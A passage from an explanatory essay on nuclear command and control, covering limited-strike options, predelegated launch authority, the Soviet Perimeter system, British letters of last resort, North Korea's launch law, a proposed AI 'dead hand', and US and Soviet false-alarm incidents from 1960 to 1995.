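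The clearest recent addition to the smaller options is a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, which the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for and the navy had deployed by February 2020. Outside analysts put its yield at about 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's and a small fraction of that of the standard warhead on the same missile. The United States already had low-yield bombs, but an aircraft had to carry them to the target. A president can now order a low-yield strike by ballistic missile, which arrives within minutes of launch and is hard for air defenses to stop.

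| Change | What a president could newly order | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| SIOP-63 (1962) | Attacks on military targets only; easier exclusion of whole countries | About 18 months after McNamara first saw SIOP-62 |
| NSDM-242 (1974) | Small prepared strikes under a national policy; selected parts of the main plan | About 2 years |
| PD-59 (1980) | In principle, strikes chosen in sequence and improvised during a war | Unclear; replaced after 15 months |
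| 2018 review | A low-yield strike by submarine missile | About 2 years |

### How to make an attack smaller

**Withholding** a group of targets is quick because the rest of the plan already exists, but a president can remove only the groups that planners made separable. Withholding was harder in 1961, when bombers depended on earlier strikes to clear their path. Ballistic missiles depend on one another much less, so leaving some in their silos adds little risk to the others.

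Ordering a selected attack is also quick if planners have already prepared it. Preparing a new one takes longer, and Odom told Brzezinski in 1977 that the "real issue" was how fast staff could prepare smaller strikes in a crisis. Odom thought the existing limited options were useful practice for planners but doubted that a president would choose one. Knight-Boyle's interviews suggest that it is now fairly easy to retarget a few weapons but not hundreds.

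A president can also hold back submarines. The PD-59 draft called for keeping the most survivable weapons in the reserve, including some that he could withhold for a long time. They would preserve the threat of a larger attack, which is supposed to make the enemy stop after a smaller one. This works only if he can still order their use and the enemy knows they survived.

A conventional reply uses no nuclear weapons, and an enemy is less likely to mistake a few cruise missiles for the start of an all-out attack. But conventional weapons destroy far less, and many take hours to arrive. A conventional reply is more realistic after a single nuclear explosion in a regional war than during a half-hour missile attack.

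### When the small options disappear

In October 1977 Carter joined a telephone drill, code-named Ivory Item, that simulated a surprise attack by Soviet ICBMs. The National Security Archive found three possible responses in the briefing material for these drills. One was the "minimum" version of a Major Attack Option, which would limit deaths and spare the Soviet government so that the two sides could negotiate. Another was the complete version, with nothing withheld. Details of the third remain secret. The Archive estimates that a Major Attack Option probably involved hundreds of warheads, possibly well over a thousand.

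The material also listed five Selected Attack Options, but these were for a mounting crisis rather than a surprise attack. The president had fewer small options when there was less warning. Carter learned after the drill that he would get 17 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack and just over five minutes' warning of an attack from submarines. The organizers had chosen an ICBM attack for the drill to leave time for discussion.

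According to the charts, the minimum option had two "major disadvantages", but censors removed the explanation of both. The Archive infers that the briefers preferred the larger attack. That is plausible, but the missing lines may just have listed the military targets that a smaller attack would leave standing, which a president would need to know.

Silo missiles create a stronger pressure to respond on a large scale. A leader with 400 of them might answer a warning by firing ten. If the attack is real and aimed at the silos, it may destroy the other 390 within minutes, so anyone who wants to use them has a reason to fire them all. Ten submarine missiles fired an hour later would do similar damage without that pressure, and by then the leader would know what the enemy had hit. Launching on warning is therefore a poor way to carry out a small response.

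Targeting an enemy's missiles adds pressure to launch quickly, because the attack has to arrive before they are fired, whereas a factory can still be struck the next day. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) concludes that keeping ICBMs on high alert for strikes on Soviet forces increased the risk of accidental war.

PD-59 called for both kinds of response. Under the May draft, the United States would not rely on launching on warning, but planners would prepare the option, especially for vulnerable ICBMs. Odom and his colleague Jasper Welch had objected to such language as "operationally a very dangerous thing". Brown wanted the language, and Carter signed a directive that included it. By then Strategic Air Command was already training its missile crews to launch on warning.

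General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces from 1991 to 1994, thought this option had come to dominate in practice. In an interview published in 1998, he told the writer Jonathan Schell that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks. But the people who ran the forces never accepted losing so many weapons, he said, and they built a process that pushed the president toward launching before the warheads landed.

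The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review states that a credible response does not depend on launching under attack. That answers the charge that a president has to launch early, but it is a weaker answer to Butler, who was describing how officers presented the choice. He was campaigning against nuclear weapons by the time he spoke, but he had also run the system, and the 1977 options fit his account.

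### Restraint or an easier first step

Supporters of limited options argue that a president can't show restraint without them. The PD-59 papers described the danger as being "paralyzed in a crisis between cataclysmic options and capitulation". Brown's 1977 report relied on the reasoning that Powell later modeled as limited retaliation. Brown didn't guarantee success, but thought even a low chance of it justified the attempt when the alternative was all-out war.

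Critics worried that such plans would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Herbert Scoville, a former official, said of PD-59 that looking for "less fearsome options" would make leaders less inhibited about using nuclear weapons. After a doubtful warning, a president who would never launch thousands of warheads might launch three. If the warning were false, three warheads would do far less harm than the full plan, but they would still start a nuclear war.

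The other side might also not recognize a limited strike as limited. General John Meyer, the head of Strategic Air Command, doubted in 1973 that the Soviets would regard anything "exceeding a few missiles" as limited, particularly in a crisis. The smallest option in the main plan that year used 2,500 warheads. Kissinger expected Soviet leaders to look for excuses not to escalate, while William Colby, the director of the CIA, thought they might escalate through misunderstanding. The CIA concluded in 1974 that the Soviets were more likely to adopt limited strikes in Europe or against China than limited intercontinental strikes.

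Low-yield warheads reduce the damage, but the enemy can't tell that the yield is low until a warhead explodes. A radar operator can count incoming missiles but can't tell whether one of them carries a 5-kiloton warhead or several much larger ones. Launching very few missiles is a better signal of restraint, and that signal would be clearer if the enemy had time to wait for the impact.

Choosing the wrong targets can also prevent an enemy from responding with restraint. An attack under PD-59 would have initially focused on "military and control targets". Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centers. The minimum option in the 1977 drill avoided that mistake. On this evidence, the case for limited options is strongest when they are very small, leave the other government able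 to give orders, and use forces that don't have to launch immediately.

A president might ignore a good limited option, or refuse to launch at all if the plans offered only massive ones. McNamara wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and he believed they had accepted this. The plans of the time nevertheless included large first strikes. Carter's choice in the 1977 drill would be better evidence than any plan. The Archive thinks he probably ordered retaliation, but doesn't know which option he picked or whether he waited for the warheads to land. After the drill, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the participants to destroy any tapes and transcripts.

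## Systems designed to retaliate when leaders cannot

Every option in those war plans required a president's decision, and an attack on Washington might kill him before he could make it. Several governments have prepared for their leader's death in an attack by giving commanders permission in advance, locking a letter of instructions in a submarine's safe, or building a sensor system that can transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker. As far as outsiders can tell, all of these arrangements still require a person to act, unlike Kahn's Doomsday Machine, which left the response to a computer.

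### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

Dwight Eisenhower first authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft, in April 1956. In May 1957 he approved guidelines for much wider predelegation, which his officials spent more than two years turning into instructions. Burr (2001), who edited the National Security Archive's release of the instructions, lists the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic among those who received this authority. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

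John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the policy. Johnson's national security adviser summarized it for him in a short memo, *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (Bundy, 1964), which covers four situations.

| Situation | Duty to contact the president first | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
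| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | The same | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US has happened | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

In the fourth situation, Burr points out, the US commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons.

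These were permissions, so a commander who had lost contact with Washington could still wait. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* told the head of Strategic Air Command to ensure that nobody "assumed" the authority "through accident or misinformation". This authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to try every available means of communication. He could assume that an attack had occurred only after establishing that none worked. He also had to warn his aircrews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

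Losing contact with leaders is weak evidence of an attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied command arrangements in the Pacific for RAND, reported that the commander in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. The commander had also delegated his authority to subordinates, who regularly lost contact with him. If Ellsberg was right, officers far below the few people Eisenhower had chosen could, during a radio outage, have believed they had the right to use nuclear weapons. Papers published by the National Security Archive show that Eisenhower had not wanted anyone to delegate the authority further without his specific approval.

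His staff had noticed other loose wording. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* reviews a 1958 draft for the National Security Council. The draft defined an attack to include a submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater, and it let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft engaged in an attack came from the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether such a craft might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also saw that permission to strike "all elements of the attacking forces", including those on Soviet-bloc territory, could turn defense into retaliation once the weapons had a long enough range. By 1964 the instructions ruled out attacks on the Soviet Union in response to an assault overseas.

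As written, some of this authority favored smaller responses. The historian Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, describes a 1957 text that allowed commanders to use only the number and size of weapons, and strike only the military targets, that were "necessary". But if the president was dead and the United States was under attack, the standing orders called for a much larger response.

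According to the *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explained to Johnson on October 14, 1968, that orders code-named Furtherance required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. This applied even if the attack was small or accidental, or came from only one of them. Clifford proposed that commanders be able to make a limited response against one country, and that they answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

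Clifford's account is hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. Eisenhower's instructions referred to retaliating against the enemy "identified as responsible", and Bundy mentioned only the Soviet Union. The discrepancy may exist because commanders had permission to retaliate against one enemy but held a war plan that attacked two. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that since 1962 a president could withhold strikes on a particular country, and that Furtherance apparently contained no such instruction for China. For about six years, then, it was easier for a living president to spare China than for the officers who would act for him if he died.

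The instructions were secret. When Barry Goldwater raised predelegation in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that it existed, and the public learned of it only in the early 1980s. A backup can't deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it, so the instructions did little to bind the president in the way Schelling described. Their purpose was to make a reply possible. It is not publicly known whether any such authority survives, but in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted unnamed sources who said that some elements did.

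### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union started developing its own backup, Perimeter, in 1974. Its leaders feared that accurate missiles from American submarines could kill them within minutes of launch. PD-59 gave them more reason to fear this in 1980 by putting "control targets" among the first to be struck. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop the system, described how it made the decision in an interview with *Wired*. David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, described the bunker and the rockets. Together their accounts give this sequence:

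1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. The rest of the time it is largely dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If they register explosions, the system checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work.
4. If a link works and some time passes without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. Officials who can order retaliation are presumably still alive.
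5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. Hoffman says there were three of them.
6. The officers decide whether to launch small command rockets. As these fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

A satellite alarm like the one Petrov rejected could not start this sequence, because the sensors respond only to explosions. The check on communications guards against a single accidental detonation. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors and cut the cables to Moscow, but it would not raise radiation levels.

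Leaving the system off in peacetime is probably the strongest safeguard. If it would give one false signal in a century of continuous running (an invented figure), switching it on for only two weeks in every decade would cut the average yearly risk from 1% to about 0.004%. False signals are more likely in a war, when conventional bombs shake the ground and cut cables, but even if they were twenty times as likely, the yearly risk would stay below 0.1%.

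Those two weeks would still be dangerous. RAND analysts consider a false indication from Perimeter one of the three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war with Russia could start. The other two are a false alarm from early-warning systems and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders.

### Was Perimeter ever fully automatic?

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* opinion article, Blair (1993) wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if an attack wiped out the top commanders. His evidence included a test on November 13, 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. By later accounts, the first was a command rocket whose radio signal launched the second.

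If so, the test showed that the last step could work without a crew at the missile, but not who or what would launch the command rocket in a war. "Automatic" may therefore describe the missiles correctly even if officers in the bunker decide whether to launch. In 2007 Blair called the system "semi-automatic".

Former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether the system was fully automatic when an American defense contractor interviewed them in the early 1990s. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said sensors would trigger the launch of all missiles once someone had activated the system in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research institute, said designers had produced an automatic version but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviets had considered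 an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms adviser, said the system was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic.

When these interviews became public in 2009, Smith (2009) wrote in *The Dead Hand* that they raised the possibility that the Soviets had removed the need for any human decision. There is better evidence that a launch required a bunker crew. Yarynich, who worked on the system, held this view, and Podvig also thinks a launch needs human input. Hoffman concluded that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic design and abandoned it. Apart from the dispute over whether anything was deployed, this view fits what Surikov, Danilevich and Katayev said, and only Korobushin's account conflicts with it. Nobody has published technical documents that would settle the question.

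The officers could physically refuse, because the rockets would not fly unless they acted. According to Hoffman, Yarynich thought an officer might well refuse, since half the world would already be in ruins and nobody would be left to punish him. But officials could have chosen the crew for obedience and drilled them to launch once the conditions were met, and the crew's orders are still secret.

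The officers' refusal would matter much more than an American missile crew's, because no second crew is known to have had the same job. Choosing a smaller response looks harder than refusing, because Hoffman describes the rockets as launching all the remaining missiles, and there is no public evidence that the officers could select only some of them.

Russian officials say Perimeter still exists. Sergey Karakayev, the head of the missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it worked and had been improved, but warned it might become ineffective after the American withdrawal from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. In 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", as The Moscow Times (2020) reported. It is unclear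 from these statements whether the bunker crew has more or less to do now than in the Soviet system.

### A letter in a submarine's safe

A new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. The letter tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister and whoever was designated to decide in the prime minister's place. Each letter stays locked in a safe, and officials destroy all four unread when the prime minister leaves office.

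The trigger is the captain's conclusion that no British government is left. He must first complete a series of checks, which reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4. Four main choices for the letter have been reported by the historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the people involved, and by others: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the submarine under an ally's command.

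A prime minister can therefore leave a letter ordering restraint after their death without weakening deterrence, because an enemy cannot read it. The prime minister has no reason to bluff in public and only needs to keep quiet about the order.

Some leaders would probably use that freedom. James Callaghan, a former prime minister, said he would have ordered retaliation if he had thought it necessary, though with terrible doubts. Denis Healey, who as defence secretary might have had to decide in the prime minister's place, later said he would not have retaliated.

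The letter of last resort is a poor way to order a smaller attack. A prime minister writes it in the first days in office, perhaps years before a war, without knowing who will attack or what Britain will have lost. If the letter lets the captain use his own judgment, he has more choice, since he could fire one missile or none. He would know little more about the war than Perimeter's officers, but he would have more time. As long as his submarine stays hidden, he can spend days listening for a surviving authority.

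### North Korea's "automatic" strike

A North Korean law of September 2022 states that if a hostile attack endangers the command system of the country's nuclear forces, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. In May 2026 the South Korean government released a revised North Korean constitution, and many news reports said it contained the same wording.

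The analyses of the constitution instead describe delegation of the authority to use nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates Article 89 as saying that Kim Jong Un commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority" to use them to the state nuclear command organization. The institute's summary has "should" in place of "may", which would make delegation sound like a duty. Like the translation, *Quick Take* (2026) from 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, treats delegation as optional.

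The article concerns people, because an organization can use delegated authority only through its officers. The 2022 law is less clear, because "automatic" could describe a standing order to fire as well as a machine. 38 North thinks the constitution most likely discloses arrangements that have existed for years, while the Institute for the Study of War calls this the first time that North Korea has mentioned delegation. They could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the 2022 wording already amounted to delegation. There is no public evidence that North Korea has a machine that launches missiles by itself.

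The institute connects the change to South Korean plans to strike Kim and his missile launchers before or during a war, and to North Korea's growing number of mobile missiles, which may lose contact with the capital. It also doubts that Kim, who insists on absolute control, would hand over the authority.

The North Korean law's wording about endangered command is more worrying than the word "automatically". Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and dead communication links, while the law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, which could be a conventional missile landing near a headquarters while Kim is still alive. Officers might then have only minutes to decide what counts as danger, possibly with no way to ask him. The published texts leave open whether Kim would delegate before a war or after an attack began, whether his officers could wait, and whether the plan includes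 anything smaller than a full strike.

### The case for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" because the time to decide on a response was shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby could strike six minutes after launch, less than half the time a submarine's ballistic missile would take. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until they had destroyed the command system.

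They considered three other options. The United States could build forces more likely to survive an attack, such as ICBMs on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could put its own fast missiles near Russia and China to frighten them into arms control. Their fourth option was the AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and AI would detect the attack, pick from the approved responses and direct the forces. They noted that this goes well beyond Perimeter, since the system would choose the response based on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

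The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI "is no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. They also recognized that AI cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as a program learns Go. They added that their main concern was not which option the United States chose, as long as it faced the problem of time. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, nonetheless described their solution as giving AI control of the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the argument in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

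O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The strongest reason for agreeing with him is the submarine force. Hypersonic missiles threaten silos, airfields and headquarters, but their speed does not make hidden submarines easier to find. Lowther and McGiffin's first option relies on forces that survive a first strike. They object that this option means accepting many American deaths in that strike, but automatic retaliation would not save those people either, because it cannot stop missiles already in flight. Their other objection, that the attack might kill the leaders and cut communications, is stronger. It supports building sturdier communications and keeping successors away from Washington, with predelegation to an officer if those measures fail.

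False alarms are a bigger danger for this system than for Perimeter because it would respond to incoming weapons, before any explosions could confirm the attack. It would also have to run all the time to be useful against a surprise attack. Faster analysis does little about weapons that the sensors cannot detect. Lowering the detection threshold to catch a stealthy cruise missile would cause more false alarms, with no one there to reject them.

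An automatic system also gives hackers more to gain. An intruder who puts false missile tracks on an officer's screen still has to fool the officer, and then the president. With the proposed system, fooling the software would be enough. A country or terrorist group might try to start a war between two other countries this way. An enemy who learned which attacks triggered which responses could also plan a strike just below the threshold.

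### Waiting with a backup in place

The arrangements differ most in what the person at the end of the chain may do.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who acts next | Can they decline? | Can they do less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US predelegation before October 1968 | Attack on the US, no contact with the president | A senior commander | Physically, but the orders called for retaliation | Apparently not under the orders |
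| US predelegation after October 1968 | The same | A senior commander | Unclear from the released text | Yes, against one country |
| Perimeter | Activation, nuclear explosions, dead links to the General Staff | Officers in a bunker | Probably | No public evidence of it |
| British letters | The captain concludes that the government is gone | The captain | Yes, if the letter orders restraint or leaves it to him | Yes, if the letter leaves it to him |
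| North Korea | An attack that endangers nuclear command | Probably officers with delegated authority | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | Software detects an incoming attack | The software | Nobody is there to decline | Only if the president approved it in advance |

Perimeter and the British letters take effect only after the leaders are lost, which can make a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich described Perimeter as a buffer against hasty decisions. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, another Soviet source, said the system was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

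The earlier launch threshold shows how this could work. A leader should launch only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds 1/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the harm of waiting through a real attack divided by the harm of starting a war by mistake. Suppose a leader who expects to die without retaliating sets *h* at 0.25. His threshold is 80%, so he would launch on an alarm with a 91% chance of being real. If a backup system lowers *h* to 0.05, the threshold rises to 95% and he waits.

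This requires the leader to believe in the backup. Perimeter helps with that even if the enemy has never heard of it, so the secrecy that makes it a poor deterrent does no harm here. But the benefit depends on the system waiting to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's system would launch on warning, removing the leader's chance to wait.

A backup also changes who chooses the response if the attack is real. Perimeter's officers would know that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the General Staff had stopped answering. They might not know who had fired, whether it was an accident, or whether the other side was trying to arrange a ceasefire. Even if they could use the rockets to launch only a few missiles, they would have no authority to negotiate and perhaps no way to tell the enemy that they intended to stop there. A single warhead on the capital could therefore bring the same reply as an all-out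 attack, which was the defect Clifford found in Furtherance.

A leader can reduce this problem by approving a limited response in advance, as Johnson did, but the officer who receives permission still has to work out what kind of attack has taken place. Keeping a successor alive and in contact reduces the problem more, because a surviving vice president or cabinet member could order one missile, or none, and then talk to the other side. The Carter and Reagan administrations worked on plans for this, known as continuity of government, and Burr says it is not public whether they have replaced predelegation.

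## Case histories of people and automated alarms

There is no public evidence that anyone has ever had to use Perimeter's rockets or act on a letter of last resort. Warning officers have had much more practice, because their machines have often reported attacks that weren't happening. These are the best-known cases:

| Alarm | Cause | What the machines reported | Highest level it reached | When people rejected it |
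|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | A missile attack | NORAD | Quickly; exact time unclear |
| NORAD, November 9, 1979 | Test data on live screens | A mass attack | Senior officers' conference; by one account, Brzezinski | In under six minutes |
| NORAD, June 3, 1980 | A failed computer chip | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 ICBMs | Senior officers' conference | Informally within minutes, formally after 29 |
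| Soviet satellites, September 26, 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Five ICBMs | Commanders above Petrov | Within minutes, by Petrov |
| Russian radar, January 25, 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | A possible submarine missile | Boris Yeltsin, by his own account | Within minutes |

The Thule alarm came from a new radar built to detect missiles about 3,000 miles away. The moon is about eighty times farther, so its echo took two and a half seconds to return, and the computers registered it as something much closer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says only that people soon understood the report was false. In a popular version of the story, a Canadian officer at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on America hard to believe.

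### How often alarms went up the chain

The best official figures come from Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the 1980 alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they counted telephone conferences of three kinds. Duty officers held a missile display conference to compare their data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and began measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

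| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

In early 1980, officers were dismissing a possible threat every two or three days. Most of the conferences they held to assess these threats began because a sensor had detected something real, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket. Until June 1980, nobody kept records of false messages created inside the computers, although NORAD staff guessed that there were two or three a year. Faults of this kind produced the military's most alarming screens, those of November 1979 and June 1980.

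The other two threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening to the call at four in the morning and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer at the Pentagon considered calling Brzezinski and the defense secretary but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom was glad that he could have reached the president instantly, but noted that the president would have had only uncertain data.

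Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that in March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four real missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and that the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

These counts cover only eighteen months. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, had already recorded a third threat assessment call by June 21, 1978. It ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer mistake. According to its testimony, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in 1985 that false events were continuing despite repairs.

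### Test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens of NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The U.S. Space Force says the simulation was part of a software test that was supposed to use an offline backup. Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a top secret memo. Odom passed the memo to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

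NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. Officers at the other two centers saw contradictions in less than a minute, because they also received some data directly from the sensors. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either. Brown wrote that officers conclusively ruled out an attack within six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes after the test data appeared, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

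Accounts differ about what the nuclear forces did in those minutes. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his version is more likely to be right, because he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event and had the commands' reports. Later writers may have confused this alarm with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews did board their planes. In the November alarm, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

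The same confusion may affect the dating of the famous telephone call to Brzezinski. Robert Gates, who worked for him and later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979. The hour and the numbers fit June 3, 1980, at least as well, because that alarm began at about half past two in the morning and the screens showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so it is weak evidence of how close either alarm came to reaching the president.

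Nobody fully explained the fault. In a March 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce it and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused the money.

Brown was reassured by a design that let human judgment "override computer mistakes". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Both had a point. The officers had quickly judged the alarm false, but Soviet commanders took no part in that judgment and could have learned of the American alert measures before learning of the mistake. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether one side's alert could set off the other's. A US defense official said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

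### Half an hour in June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command centers to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a chip that cost less than fifty cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the night of June 3 from declassified papers that do not always agree. These are his main times, in Washington time:

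| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | The screen has cleared; crews stop the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
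| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally says "no" |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for not believing the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different command centers were seeing different attacks. According to the senators, every center had concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

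The formal decision that there was no threat came 29 minutes after the first false report. Warheads from nearby submarines would have landed well before then, and ICBMs would have been about to land. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the larger conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, because NORAD had already rejected the data more than once. Calling the larger conference also started further alert measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours.

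Three days later, NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time duty officers resolved the warning on a call, without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists such a conference on June 6, probably by mistake. Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for thirteen minutes after the duty officers' call ended.

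Hart and Goldwater thought the system had worked because people had "correctly evaluated" the error and had taken only steps they could reverse. Starting bomber engines does not launch a nuclear attack, and it would have saved the aircraft if the attack had been real. Podvig draws the harsher lesson that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". Operators could see from the sensors that no attack was under way, but they kept following checklists that required them to respond to the numbers on the screen. He suggests that a checklist should have let them say they did not trust the machine and did not know why it was behaving that way.

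The repairs supported his criticism. NORAD had been unable to see what its computers were sending to the other centers, so the military gave it a display of the outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. He could have made that comparison before June 1980, but his instructions did not require it before alerting the bombers.

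Podvig thinks an AI-generated assessment could be even harder to question, since NORAD's staff might not know how the software had reached it.

The chip may not explain everything. Brown told Carter that engineers could not make it fail again in tests. Podvig points out that random twos do not account for the 9,000 missiles shown on one screen during a brief earlier episode on May 28, or the six shown on another screen on June 6.

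### What Petrov did

Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the computer reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed an attack.

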